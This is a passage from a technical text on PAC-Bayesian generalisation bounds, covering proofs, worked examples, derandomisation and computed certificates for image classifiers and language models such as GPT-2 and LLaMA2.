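E_S[ E_P[ e^φ(h) ] ] = E_P[ E_S[ e^φ(h) ] ] ≤ 2√n

Swapping the two averages requires a prior that does not depend on the sample. Suppose the developer instead trained a network on random labels and then chose a "prior" that always picks this network. With Q equal to P, the KL divergence and the training error would both be zero, and the theorem would appear to limit the true error to 0.02%, when it is actually 90%.

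Markov's inequality says that a positive random quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. Applied to E_P[e^φ(h)], it gives

E_P[ e^φ(h) ] ≤ 2√n/δ

with probability at least 1 − δ. For such samples, the change-of-measure inequality becomes

E_Q[ n·kl( r̂(h) ‖ r(h) ) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)

for every Q. Since kl is convex, Jensen's inequality shows that kl( r̂(Q) ‖ r(Q) ) is at most the average of kl( r̂(h) ‖ r(h) ) over Q. Dividing by n completes the proof.

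Markov's inequality is the only probabilistic step in the proof, and it is applied to a single quantity that does not depend on Q. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives this as the reason the argument works for uncountably many models. For the same reason, the developer can try a thousand posteriors on the same data and report the one with the smallest bound. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step. For models that are either right or wrong on each example, he shows that the average of e^φ(h) is at least √n, so removing the logarithmic term would require a different kind of proof.

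### A worked example

Suppose n = 50,000, the KL divergence is 5,000 nats, the average training error is 1%, and δ = 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) is about 9.1, and the numerator is 5,009.1. In the square-root form, dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a penalty of 22.4 points and a limit of about 23%. In the kl form, dividing by 50,000 gives 0.1002, and the largest p for which kl(0.01‖p) is at most that value is about 13%. The table repeats the calculation for other divergences.

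| KL divergence (nats) | Limit, square-root form | Limit, kl form |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 5,000 | 23.4% | 12.8% |
| 50,000 | 71.7% | 65.4% |

As with the held-out bound, the square-root form loses the most tightness when mistakes are rare, because it allows for as much random variation as a fair coin has.

A divergence of 5,000 nats means the prior gave very little probability to the models that training produced. If the posterior is the prior restricted to a set of good models, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/ε), where ε is the share of the prior on that set. For 5,000 nats, ε is about one in 10^2171. Random sampling from the prior would never find a model in that set, but the bound is still useful because it depends on ε only through its logarithm.

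Picard-Weibel and colleagues show with a small example that the prior's average error is a poor predictor of the bound. One prior gives equal probability to two models with training errors of 0% and 50% on 500 examples, so its average is 25%. Another puts all its probability on one model with an error of 10%. With the same λ, Catoni's linear bound is 6.2% for the first prior and 15.5% for the second. The first prior does better because half of its probability is already on the model with no training errors, and moving all of the probability there gives a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.7 nats.

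### Why flat minima lower the bound

If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out. The square-root form then becomes the Occam bound with an extra ln(2√n) in the numerator. For the model with a 1,000-bit description, this term raises the penalty from 8.43 to 8.46 points.

This special case needs a list of models, each with positive prior probability. Weights that can take any real value are a problem, because a smooth prior gives every exact setting a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. The posterior must therefore be spread out. A common choice is to add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each trained weight. If the prior uses the same noise around a reference point w₀, and the trained weights are w, then

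KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ²

Here ‖w − w₀‖ is the ordinary distance between the two lists of weights. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. In the worked example, 5,000 nats correspond to a distance of 100σ. If the network has a million weights, training has moved a typical weight by 0.1σ, so the noise in it is ten times as large as that change.

Doubling σ reduces the KL divergence to 1,250 nats. If the noisy networks still have a training error of 1%, the limit from the kl form falls from 13% to 5%. But more noise usually causes more training mistakes, and if the average training error rises to 10%, the limit is 18%, higher than the original 13%. The best σ balances the KL divergence against the training error.

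σ can be large if the network's training error stays low in a wide region around its weights. Researchers call such a region a flat minimum. In a sharp minimum, small changes to the weights raise that error a lot. Flatness lowers the bound because a spread-out posterior specifies the weights less precisely and so takes less information from the data.

Flatness alone isn't enough to predict generalisation. With ReLU units, the developer can divide the weights of one layer by ten and multiply those of the next by ten without changing any answer, but the first layer then tolerates only a tenth of the noise. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, therefore argue that sharpness can predict generalisation only in combination with the size of the weights. The KL formula combines the two by dividing the distance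 from w₀ by the noise level.

Since the prior contains σ, the developer has to fix σ before seeing the data. Alternatively, the developer can fix a list of candidate values in advance and choose one after seeing the data. With 1,000 values, the bound for each gets a failure probability of δ/1,000, which adds only 6.9 nats to the numerator.

### Priors learned from part of the data

The distance ‖w − w₀‖ is much smaller if w₀ is already a good network. The developer can find such a w₀ by training on 25,000 of the 50,000 photographs, and then centre the prior on it. The final training run may use all the photographs, but the bound must calculate its training error and n from only the other 25,000. The proof still works because the prior is independent of those 25,000. Picard-Weibel and colleagues trace data-dependent priors to papers from 2006 and 2012, and report that the tightest PAC-Bayesian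 bounds for image classifiers have relied on splitting the data.

Suppose the KL divergence falls from 5,000 to 50 nats while the average training error on the second half is 1%. With n = 25,000, the kl form gives an upper bound of 1.8% instead of 13%. But if the first network also has 1% error on the second half, a held-out bound on that network gives about 1.2%.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that such priors often need a small σ to give a tight bound, because networks drawn from the prior should already have low error. But the KL formula divides by σ², so when σ is small, any further movement of the weights adds more to the KL term. The posterior then has to stay close to the prior, and the network learns almost nothing from the second half of the data.

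### What the theorem says about a single network

The theorem limits r(Q), the average true error over the posterior. This is the error of a stochastic predictor, which draws a new model for each input, as *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes. Developers normally deploy one fixed network, often the one at the centre of the noise. A limit of 12.8% on the average implies that at most about a quarter of the networks drawn from Q have a true error above 50%, but it does not limit the error of the central network. In practice the central network usually has a lower error than the networks drawn around it. A guarantee for it needs a further argument, called derandomisation.

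For two classes, one option is to let all the models in Q vote. The vote is wrong on a photograph only if models with at least half of the posterior probability are wrong, so its error is at most 2r(Q), or 25.6% in the example. Sharper bounds for votes also use the variance of the error. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) derives guarantees for single predictors, including majority votes, that are up to twice as tight as popular alternatives, although the predictors are sometimes less accurate. However, voting with many large networks takes a lot of computation, and the guarantee does not apply to any one of them.

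Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, work directly with the network at the centre. They compare its loss with the average loss of its noisy neighbours and call the difference the Jensen gap. Moving from the stochastic predictor to the centre adds exactly the Jensen gap on new data minus the Jensen gap on the training data to the generalisation gap. The Jensen gap on new data is never positive for convex losses, but neural network losses aren't convex, so the paper bounds the added amount with a Rademacher argument. The resulting terms vanish as n grows, and they depend on how fast the scores change as the weights move and how strongly they curve, which are again measures of flatness. The theorem requires a smooth loss, so it can't be applied directly to the error rate, and its version for neural networks requires smooth activation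 functions, which excludes ReLU.

### A margin bound from weight noise

Margins offer another way to turn a PAC-Bayesian bound for random networks into a bound for a single network, and this one works for ReLU networks. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro used it to prove a bound much like the spectral margin bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, but did not need the lists of matrices in their proof.

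Their first step is general. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Discard the noise that violates this condition, which at most doubles the KL divergence and adds 2 nats. For each remaining noisy network, the difference between any two scores has changed by less than γ/2. If the original network misclassifies a photograph, then every remaining noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on it. Conversely, a noisy network with a margin of at most γ/2 on a training photograph implies a margin of at most γ for the original. Applying the PAC-Bayesian theorem to the noisy networks therefore gives, for the original network,

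true error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + 4√( ( KL + ln(6n/δ) ) / (n − 1) )

It remains to find out how much noise the network tolerates. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of layer i, Uᵢ the noise in it, L the number of layers and B the length of the longest input. If the noise in each layer has a spectral norm of at most ‖Wᵢ‖/L, the paper shows that

change in the scores ≤ e · B · ( ∏ ‖Wᵢ‖ ) · Σ ( ‖Uᵢ‖ / ‖Wᵢ‖ )

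The proof bounds the change in the network's output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the size of the incoming change by at most ‖Wᵢ‖ + ‖Uᵢ‖ and adds a new change from its own noise. The factors of (1 + 1/L) from all the layers multiply to at most e.

The largest σ that keeps the change below γ/4 is inversely proportional to the product of the norms. With a prior centred on zero, the KL divergence is at most the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the penalty is

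√( B² · L² · width · ∏‖Wᵢ‖² · Σ( ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖² ) / (γ²n) )

where ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the Frobenius norm. A final union bound covers the choice of σ, because the right value depends on the trained weights.

The noise level σ in this proof is far too small to give a useful bound for real networks. For ten layers of 512 units, each with a spectral norm of 2, and a margin γ as large as the longest input, the formula gives a σ of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁸. The KL term is then at least 4.7 × 10¹⁵ nats, while the training set has 50,000 examples. The noise must be this small because the proof requires the scores to stay stable on every possible input.

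The paper acknowledges that the final version of the bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky is always at least as good as its own, and that numerical PAC-Bayesian calculations are much tighter than either. Even under favourable assumptions, the paper's bound can beat the VC bound only if the weight matrices have some structure, such as many similar units in a layer, which random matrices lack. The useful part of the paper is the proof, which explains the product of norms as a worst-case estimate of a network's sensitivity to noise. A developer can instead measure how much noise harms the network's performance on the training photographs, but then loses the guarantee for the network without noise.

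### Keeping one draw from the posterior

Disintegrated bounds avoid the assumption about margins. The developer draws one network from the posterior, keeps it, and gets a guarantee for that network. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) credits the idea to Catoni and to Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret, who published it separately in 2007.

The proof is shorter than that of the original theorem. Draw a sample, compute the posterior Q from it by a fixed procedure, and draw h from Q. The average of (P(h)/Q(h))·e^φ(h) over both draws equals the average of e^φ(h) over samples and models from the prior, which is at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over both draws,

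kl( r̂(h) ‖ r(h) ) ≤ ( ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

This is a special case of a theorem that Omar Rivasplata and coauthors published in 2020. The log ratio for the chosen network replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of that log ratio. For Gaussian noise with a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 100 nats, so a typical draw still has a limit of about 13%.

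This comes with two restrictions. The developer must decide in advance how to compute Q from the data, whereas the original theorem covers all posteriors at once. The guarantee also applies only to the noisy network that was drawn, and redrawing until a network looks good would invalidate it.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues found that the log ratio fluctuates too much to be a good training objective. Their bound replaces it with the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that doesn't depend on the particular draw. They estimate that the extra confidence term for derandomisation is only about 0.002 for 5,000 examples. The change of divergence can loosen the bound more. In the version they use for this estimate, the Rényi divergence is exactly twice the KL divergence for Gaussians of equal variance, which would raise the limit in the worked example from 13% to about 22%. They still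 report better results in their experiments, because training with this bound is more stable.

### Bounds from an arbitrary complexity measure

In all of these bounds, the theory dictates the complexity term. Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, let the developer choose it. Take any function μ(h, S) of the model and the training sample, such as a norm of the weights, and define the posterior as the Gibbs distribution

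Q(h) proportional to e^(−μ(h, S))

Models with a low value of μ are then more likely. Suppose the prior is uniform over a bounded set of weights. Putting this Q into the disintegrated bound produces the term −μ(h, S) and a normalising constant, which is an integral over all models that nobody can compute. The paper replaces the constant with the value of μ for one random model h′ from the prior, using Markov's inequality once more. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and both models,

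kl( r̂(h) ‖ r(h) ) ≤ ( μ(h′, S) − μ(h, S) + ln(8√n/δ²) ) / n

Every term on the right is computable. The limit on the gap depends on a penalty, not on the measure itself. The penalty is how far the chosen network's value of the measure lies below a random network's, so it is large when the measure separates the two strongly. Suppose μ is n times the training error, a random network gets 90% of the training examples wrong, and the chosen network gets 1% wrong. The right-hand side is then about 0.89, and the limit on the true error is 61%. A weaker weight on the training error would shrink the penalty, but the Gibbs distribution would then favour accurate networks less.

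The paper tested the bound with a small convolutional network on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST). In one experiment, μ was the training loss plus one of five norm-based measures. Adding the norms did not tighten the bounds, but learning the prior from half of the data did. In another experiment, μ depended only on a norm, or on its distance from the norm of a trained network, and every bound was 100%. When μ came from a second neural network trained to predict the generalisation gap, the bounds were tight without a data-dependent prior.

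The last result may not amount to a guarantee. A random network is about equally bad on training and test data, so its gap is close to zero, and a measure that predicts the gap well may hardly distinguish a random network from a good one. That keeps the penalty small, but it also means that the Gibbs distribution does not strongly favour accurate networks. The experiment started from a trained network and ran ten passes of gradient descent with added noise. This procedure samples from the Gibbs distribution only in an idealised limit, and the network it produced may be a very unlikely draw. The paper acknowledges this problem for a related case, in which μ was the measured gap and the bound sometimes fell below the test error.

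## Certificates computed for image classifiers

A PAC-Bayesian theorem holds for every prior and posterior, but most choices give an error bound above 100%. A useful certificate needs either a distribution over accurate networks that is close to a prior chosen in advance, or a short description of one accurate network. Researchers have looked for both on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet.

### Optimising the noise and compressing the weights

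In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy optimised the posterior to obtain certificates below 100% for networks with many more weights than training examples. Every weight gets a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and gradient descent adjusts both to lower the PAC-Bayesian bound. Training uses a smooth loss instead of a count of mistakes, which changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Weights that hardly affect the answers can have a lot of noise added, which reduces the KL divergence, while sensitive weights keep a small standard deviation.

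María Pérez-Ortiz and coauthors extended this approach in 2021. Their method can start from a prior learned on part of the data and optimise the Gaussian distributions on the rest. No formula gives the average training error over the posterior, so the developer draws a few thousand networks from the posterior, averages their errors, and adds an allowance for sampling error.

In 2019, Wenda Zhou and coauthors applied the Occam bound at the scale of ImageNet by compressing trained networks, because a network that still works with fewer or less precise weights has a shorter description. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, by Sanae Lotfi and coauthors, uses the same bound but shortens the description by restricting training. The developer fixes starting weights w₀ and a random matrix A in advance. Training then chooses only a short list of numbers z,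 which determines all the weights through w = w₀ + Az. If z has 100 entries and the developer rounds each to one of five values, the network's description takes about 232 bits, however many weights it has.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, ran both the learned-prior method and the subspace method on MNIST and CIFAR10. They first trained a network on part of the data, then computed the bound on the rest. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, for CIFAR10. The certificates hold with 99% confidence.

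| Method | Images | Data used for pretraining | Complexity | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, learned prior | MNIST | 20% | 4.68 nats | 0.82% | 2.28% |
| Gaussian noise, learned prior | CIFAR10 | 60 or 70% | 1.62 nats | 11.33% | 14.04% |
| Subspace compression | MNIST | 20% | 0.04 KB | 0.89% | 2.45% |
| Subspace compression | CIFAR10 | 50% | 0.03 KB | 14.95% | 20.15% |

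These certificates are tight because the KL divergences in the complexity column are small. For CIFAR10 the divergence is 1.62 nats, little more than two bits, while the confidence term ln(2√n/δ) is about 10 nats. A divergence this small means that the posterior is almost the same as the prior, so nearly all of the network's accuracy came from the pretraining, which the theorem does not cover.

The same is true of the compressed network. Bazinet and colleagues report that on CIFAR10, even after an extensive search over settings, the best bounds came from lists z so short that the network improved only marginally after pretraining, if at all. The bound used about 18,000 images. If the developer had tested the pretrained network on those images instead, an error of 15% would have given a held-out bound of about 15.6%. Describing z raised the bound to 20%, with almost no gain in accuracy.

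Part of the slack on MNIST comes from sampling rather than learning. The certificate is computed from 2,000 networks drawn from the posterior, and the allowance for this sampling alone raises an average error of 0.8% to about 1.6%. Drawing more networks would shrink the allowance but take more computation.

These results support Picard-Weibel and colleagues' complaint that PAC-Bayesian certificates with learned priors explain little. A certificate whose prior uses no data would be better evidence about why training works, but it is much harder to make tight.

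### Removing a redundancy from the KL divergence

With a prior centred on zero, the KL divergence depends on the full size of the trained weights. Some of that size is arbitrary in a ReLU network. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by λ > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the incoming weights' contribution to the divergence grows as λ².

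Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, choose the scaling factors that minimise the divergence. The choice can depend on the data because the PAC-Bayesian theorem covers all posteriors at once and the rescaled posterior makes the same predictions as the original.

For example, a unit may have equally many incoming and outgoing weights, with average squared weights under the posterior that add up to 100 on the incoming side and 1 on the outgoing side. Multiplying the incoming weights by λ and dividing the outgoing weights by λ changes the total from 101 to 100λ² + 1/λ². At λ² = 0.1 the total falls to 20, with 10 from each side. Neighbouring units share weights, so changing one unit's factor affects the best factor for the next. The algorithm therefore updates the units in turn, using an exact formula for each. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that for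 a Gaussian prior centred on zero this procedure converges to the single best set of factors, because the problem is convex in the logarithms of the factors.

The method was tested on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR10 network with about 5.2 million. The KL divergence typically fell to a quarter of its original value and the bound to half, as expected if the penalty grows like the square root of the divergence. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous. But a bound that starts just over 100% is still above 50% after halving, while the networks' test errors were about 2.5% on average for MNIST and 14% for CIFAR10.

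Ideally, the divergence would compare distributions over functions instead of weights, which would remove every redundancy of this kind. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the theorem also holds for a representation of the network that rescaling does not change, and that the divergence between distributions over this representation is never larger than the one they compute. The representation's coordinates include the product of the weights along every path from input to output. These products are not Gaussian even when the weights are, and the products for paths that share a weight are dependent, so nobody has a practical way to calculate this divergence exactly.

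### Certifying an unmodified network through a surrogate

The certificates in the table above apply to a noisy or compressed network, but developers usually want to deploy an ordinary one. Bazinet and colleagues use unlabelled images to connect the two networks. Let f be the target, the network the developer wants to deploy, and let h be a surrogate that already has a certificate.

If f and h give a photograph the same label, they are either both right or both wrong. So f can be wrong only if h is wrong or the two networks disagree, which gives

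r(f) ≤ r(h) + Pr( f and h disagree )

Measuring disagreement requires no labels. The developer runs both networks on m unlabelled images that were not used to train either, counts the disagreements, and applies Langford's exact binomial bound to the count. Adding the result to the certificate for h gives a certificate for f. If each bound fails with probability at most δ, their sum fails with probability at most 2δ. The validity of the certificate does not depend on the size, architecture or training method of f.

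Besides the two kinds of surrogate in the earlier table, the paper uses networks trained on a small subset of the data, with the remaining labelled examples as a test set. If the developer picks the subset after looking at all the data, a union bound has to cover every subset that could have been chosen. For 4,320 images out of 43,200, this adds a term of about 14,000 nats, and the upper limit on the error rate is 30% even if the network makes no mistakes on the other 38,880. A subset drawn at random needs no union bound, because the remaining images are an ordinary test set. One of the methods, Pick-To-Learn, selects its subset during training and has its own, tighter bound.

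The following table gives the certificates for the targets, again at 99% confidence. The last row, calculated from the targets' test errors, shows the held-out bound the developer could expect from the same 10,800 MNIST or 9,000 CIFAR10 images if those images had labels.

| Source of the limit | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Surrogate from subspace compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
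| Surrogate from Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Surrogate with Gaussian noise | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate trained on the best chosen subset | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| Norm-based bound, no surrogate | 3.1 × 10⁸% | 3.8 × 10²¹% |
| *Measured test error of the target* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |
| Held-out bound with labels (calculated) | about 0.7% | about 6.5% |

The norm-based row shows how large the products of norms become for real networks. All the surrogate certificates are below the 90% error of random guessing, and several are low enough to be useful. The lowest come from the random subset, whose own certificate is a held-out bound, so in the best case the method tests one network on labelled data and uses unlabelled data to extend the result to a second network.

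The inequality is also loose when the surrogate h is worse than the target f. An image that h gets wrong and f gets right counts twice, once as a mistake by h and once as a disagreement. The sum therefore can't fall below 2r(h) − r(f), however much data the developer has. For the compressed CIFAR10 network, where the test error is 14.95% for h and 5.84% for f, this minimum is about 24%.

The developer can train the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled images. The bound must then hold for all surrogates at once, so the surrogate's description length enters both the certificate for h and the disagreement term. On MNIST, the certificates varied a lot with fewer than 1,000 unlabelled images and improved only marginally beyond that.

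This method makes sense when unlabelled images are plentiful and new labels are expensive, but a small labelled sample can match the best certificates in the table. For a network with a true error of 5.84%, about 80 freshly labelled images would typically give an error limit of around 17%, as good as the best CIFAR10 certificate. Matching the best MNIST certificate would take around 700 images.

### A partition bound that cannot be right

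Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report certificates for 30 ImageNet classifiers, the largest with 645 million weights, without modifying them or using a surrogate. Their method divides the space of images into 200 regions and counts how many of the 1.28 million training images fall into each. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts, the total number of training images and the confidence level.

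With randomly placed regions, the certificates range from 40% to 56% at 95% confidence. Placing the regions by clustering the validation images lowers them. A large vision transformer with a test error of 20% then gets a certificate of 30%, which would be unusually tight for a network of 304 million weights.

However, the added term does not depend on the network. With random regions it is 36.65 points for all 30 classifiers, so the certificates rank them exactly as their training errors do. Accordingly, the paper reports the same correlation with test error, 0.79, for both the training error and the bound.

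A bound of this form can't hold for trained networks. A lookup table that stores the correct label of every training image and gives a wrong answer for any other image has zero training error. Its certificate would therefore be about 37%, but its true error is close to 100%. The bound also fails for a real ImageNet network, which Zhang and colleagues trained to 95.2% accuracy on random labels. Random labels do not change how the images fall into regions, so the formula would limit the network's true error to about 41%, but that error is 99.9%.

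The proof takes the trained network as given and then wrongly treats the training images in each region as fresh independent draws. This is the same mistake as putting the training error into the held-out formula. If the network had been chosen in advance, the ordinary held-out bound would need a margin of only about 0.1 points for 1.28 million images, and the regions would be unnecessary.

The published dispute is instead about how the regions were chosen. Bazinet and colleagues object that Than and Phan placed them by clustering the training images, although the theorem requires regions that do not depend on those images. When they used random regions on MNIST and CIFAR10, the bounds were vacuous. Regions from the separate unlabelled images gave error bounds of 86.55% and 90.58%, close to random guessing. Than and Phan now state the independence requirement explicitly and acknowledge that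 their bound is vacuous for small samples. Better regions would reduce the added term but would not repair the proof.

The paper also proposes a measure called Align, which adds up the network's error in each region, weighted by the square root of the region's share of the data. Its correlation with test error is 0.986 across six networks. But the errors come from the labelled validation set, so Align is a reweighted test error and the correlation is unsurprising. The network-dependent version of the paper's added term, when estimated from the training set, had a correlation of 0.793 with test error, hardly better than that of the training error alone.

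### What a certificate adds to a held-out bound

The main argument for certificates is that they allow training on every labelled example, which matters most when examples are scarce. Suppose a developer has 50 labelled photographs and δ = 0.05. Reserving 20 for testing leaves 30 for training, and the held-out bound on the error rate is 13.9% even if the network makes no mistakes on the 20. With a PAC-Bayesian bound, the developer can use all 50 both to train the network and to compute the bound, which is 10.7% if there are no training mistakes and the KL divergence is zero. This advantage disappears once the divergence exceeds about 1.8 nats, so the prior must give a substantial share of its probability to good models. Someone with knowledge of similar problems might have such a prior. Training on all 50 photographs may also produce a better network, a benefit that comparing the bounds doesn't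 capture.

For data sets of the size of CIFAR10, the argument is weaker. Setting aside 9,000 labelled images gives a margin of less than one point for the unmodified ResNet18. The tight certificates divide the data as well, and the certified networks were less accurate, with test errors of 11.33% and 14.95% against 5.84% for the unmodified network. (The training settings differed, so the certification method may not account for the whole difference.)

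A developer can train a network by minimising a bound and report the result without setting aside a test set. However, the bound penalises any learning that requires moving far from the prior. On CIFAR10, this penalty outweighed almost everything the compressed network could have learned from 18,000 further images. A developer who cares only about accuracy would do better to train on those images in the usual way.

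Certificates are more clearly useful for comparing two versions of the same network. A developer who stores the weights at lower precision wants to know how much this could reduce accuracy. The disagreement bound can be computed from unlabelled data alone, and it limits the difference between the two versions' true errors even if neither version has a useful certificate. In tests on two text classifiers, Bazinet and colleagues obtained limits of about 2 percentage points for some versions with 4-bit weights.

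Looser bounds with a prior that uses no data explain generalisation better than the tight ones, because their penalty has to account for all of training. Rescaling helps with these looser bounds by removing a part of the penalty that has no effect on the network's behaviour.

The surrogate method does not give an error limit for a new camera. The developer can measure how often the network and its surrogate disagree on unlabelled photographs from that camera, but the inequality also requires the surrogate's error on those photographs, and the surrogate's certificate covers only the old ones. Two networks trained on the same data may agree on almost every new photograph and still be wrong about many of them.

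## Certificates computed for language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual loss is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so random guessing has a log loss of log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.62 bits per token. In most work on language models, a certificate counts as non-vacuous if it is below the loss of random guessing.

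The Occam bound does not suit next-token prediction without changes. It requires a bounded loss, but the log loss grows without limit as the probability the model gives the right token approaches zero. It also requires independent examples, but each token depends on the ones before it. Finally, its penalty grows with the length of the model's description, which can be long for a language model with billions of weights.

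### Whole documents as examples

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first non-vacuous certificates for language models trained from scratch. To limit the loss, they mix the model's predictions with random guessing:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) · (model's probability) + α/V

Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. With α = 0.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary, the loss never exceeds 18.9 bits, and the smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. The certificate applies to the smoothed model.

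To get independent examples, Lotfi and colleagues count each document as one example and use its average loss per token. This leaves far fewer examples than tokens, so the model needs a very short description. Their method, SubLoRA, combines low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with the subspace method used for image classifiers. LoRA, a common way to adapt models efficiently, changes each weight matrix only by the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, thin matrices of rank 4 have 6,144 entries instead of 589,824. SubLoRA starts from random weights, trains only these thin matrices, and generates their entries from a still shorter list of numbers.

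The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million weights), trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is wrong.

| Training method | Validation loss (bits per token) | Certificate for the loss | Certificate for top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 10.53 | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| LoRA only | 11.21 | 13.09 | 100% |
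| Short list only | 13.85 | 14.59 | 96.5% |
| Ordinary training | 4.35 | 70.76 | 100% |
| *Random guessing* | *15.62* | – | – |

The model with the best certificate performs poorly. A loss of 10.53 bits corresponds to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens, compared with 20 for a model trained in the ordinary way, and the SubLoRA model often wrote ungrammatical text. But the certificate does depend on structure in language, since the bound on top-1 error became vacuous when the researchers shuffled the tokens within each sequence.

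Lotfi and colleagues also conclude that larger models get better bounds, but the evidence for this is weak. For models with 124 to 849 million weights, the certificates for the log loss stayed between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, and those for the top-1 error did not improve steadily with size. The larger models were tuned less, so tighter certificates for them may be possible.

### Single tokens as examples

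Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token. For each token, take the loss that the preceding text would lead us to expect and subtract the actual loss. These differences depend on the earlier text, but each one averages zero whatever that text was. The running total of such differences is called a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits it in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent quantities. After a union bound over models, with probability at least 1 − δ,

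average expected loss ≤ average measured loss + Δ·√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

where m is the number of tokens, Δ is the range of the smoothed loss and P(h) is the prior probability of the model.

The expected loss on the left keeps every context from the sample and redraws only the next token, so it is not the loss on new text. If the sample contains "The cat sat on the", the bound covers other words that could have followed, but not a sentence about dogs that appears nowhere in the sample.

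Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model can't do well by memorising the ones it saw. They estimated this expected loss for four sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. But they tested only four models from one family, and they correlated accuracy with the expected loss, not the certificate. For the three sizes with published certificates, the certificates get worse as the models improve.

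| Certified model | Text | Certificate (bits per token) | Certificate for top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.39 | 58.3% |

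These certificates apply to quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, the researchers used public versions with 2 bits per weight. The quantised models' training was not restricted, so they write good text, unlike the SubLoRA models.

The largest LLaMA2 model has the worst certificate of the three because its penalty is the largest. At 2 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits, and the Amber data set has 1.2 trillion tokens. The square root in the bound is then about 0.20, and with a loss range of 18 bits the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token. For 7 billion weights, the penalty is about 1.1 bits per token. The larger model predicts the text better, but not by enough to offset its larger penalty.

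For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for tables of token frequencies. A table of how often each token follows the previous one has a certificate of 10.5 bits, and tables with longer contexts do worse because they take too many bits to describe. The smallest GPT-2 has a certificate of 7.9 bits when it is given only the last four tokens and 7.6 bits when it is given up to 1,024. These certificates are therefore good evidence that GPT-2 learned more than token frequencies, but very little evidence that it uses long contexts.

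### Why bounds can tighten as models grow

The larger models in the table are at a disadvantage because the amount of text stays the same. A developer who wants the lowest loss for a given amount of computation would increase the weights and the training text together, at about 20 tokens per weight. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* studies this case. With N weights at b bits each and D training tokens, the description length per token is roughly

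C = b · ln 2 · N/D

At 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is about 0.1 nats, however large the model is.

The paper replaces Azuma's inequality with one that takes into account how much the loss varies. Azuma's inequality multiplies the whole range of the loss by √(C/2), which would give about 2.5 nats here. The new inequality multiplies the range by C instead and adds a smaller term for the variation. The resulting bound is

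loss of the certified model ≤ training loss of the original + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

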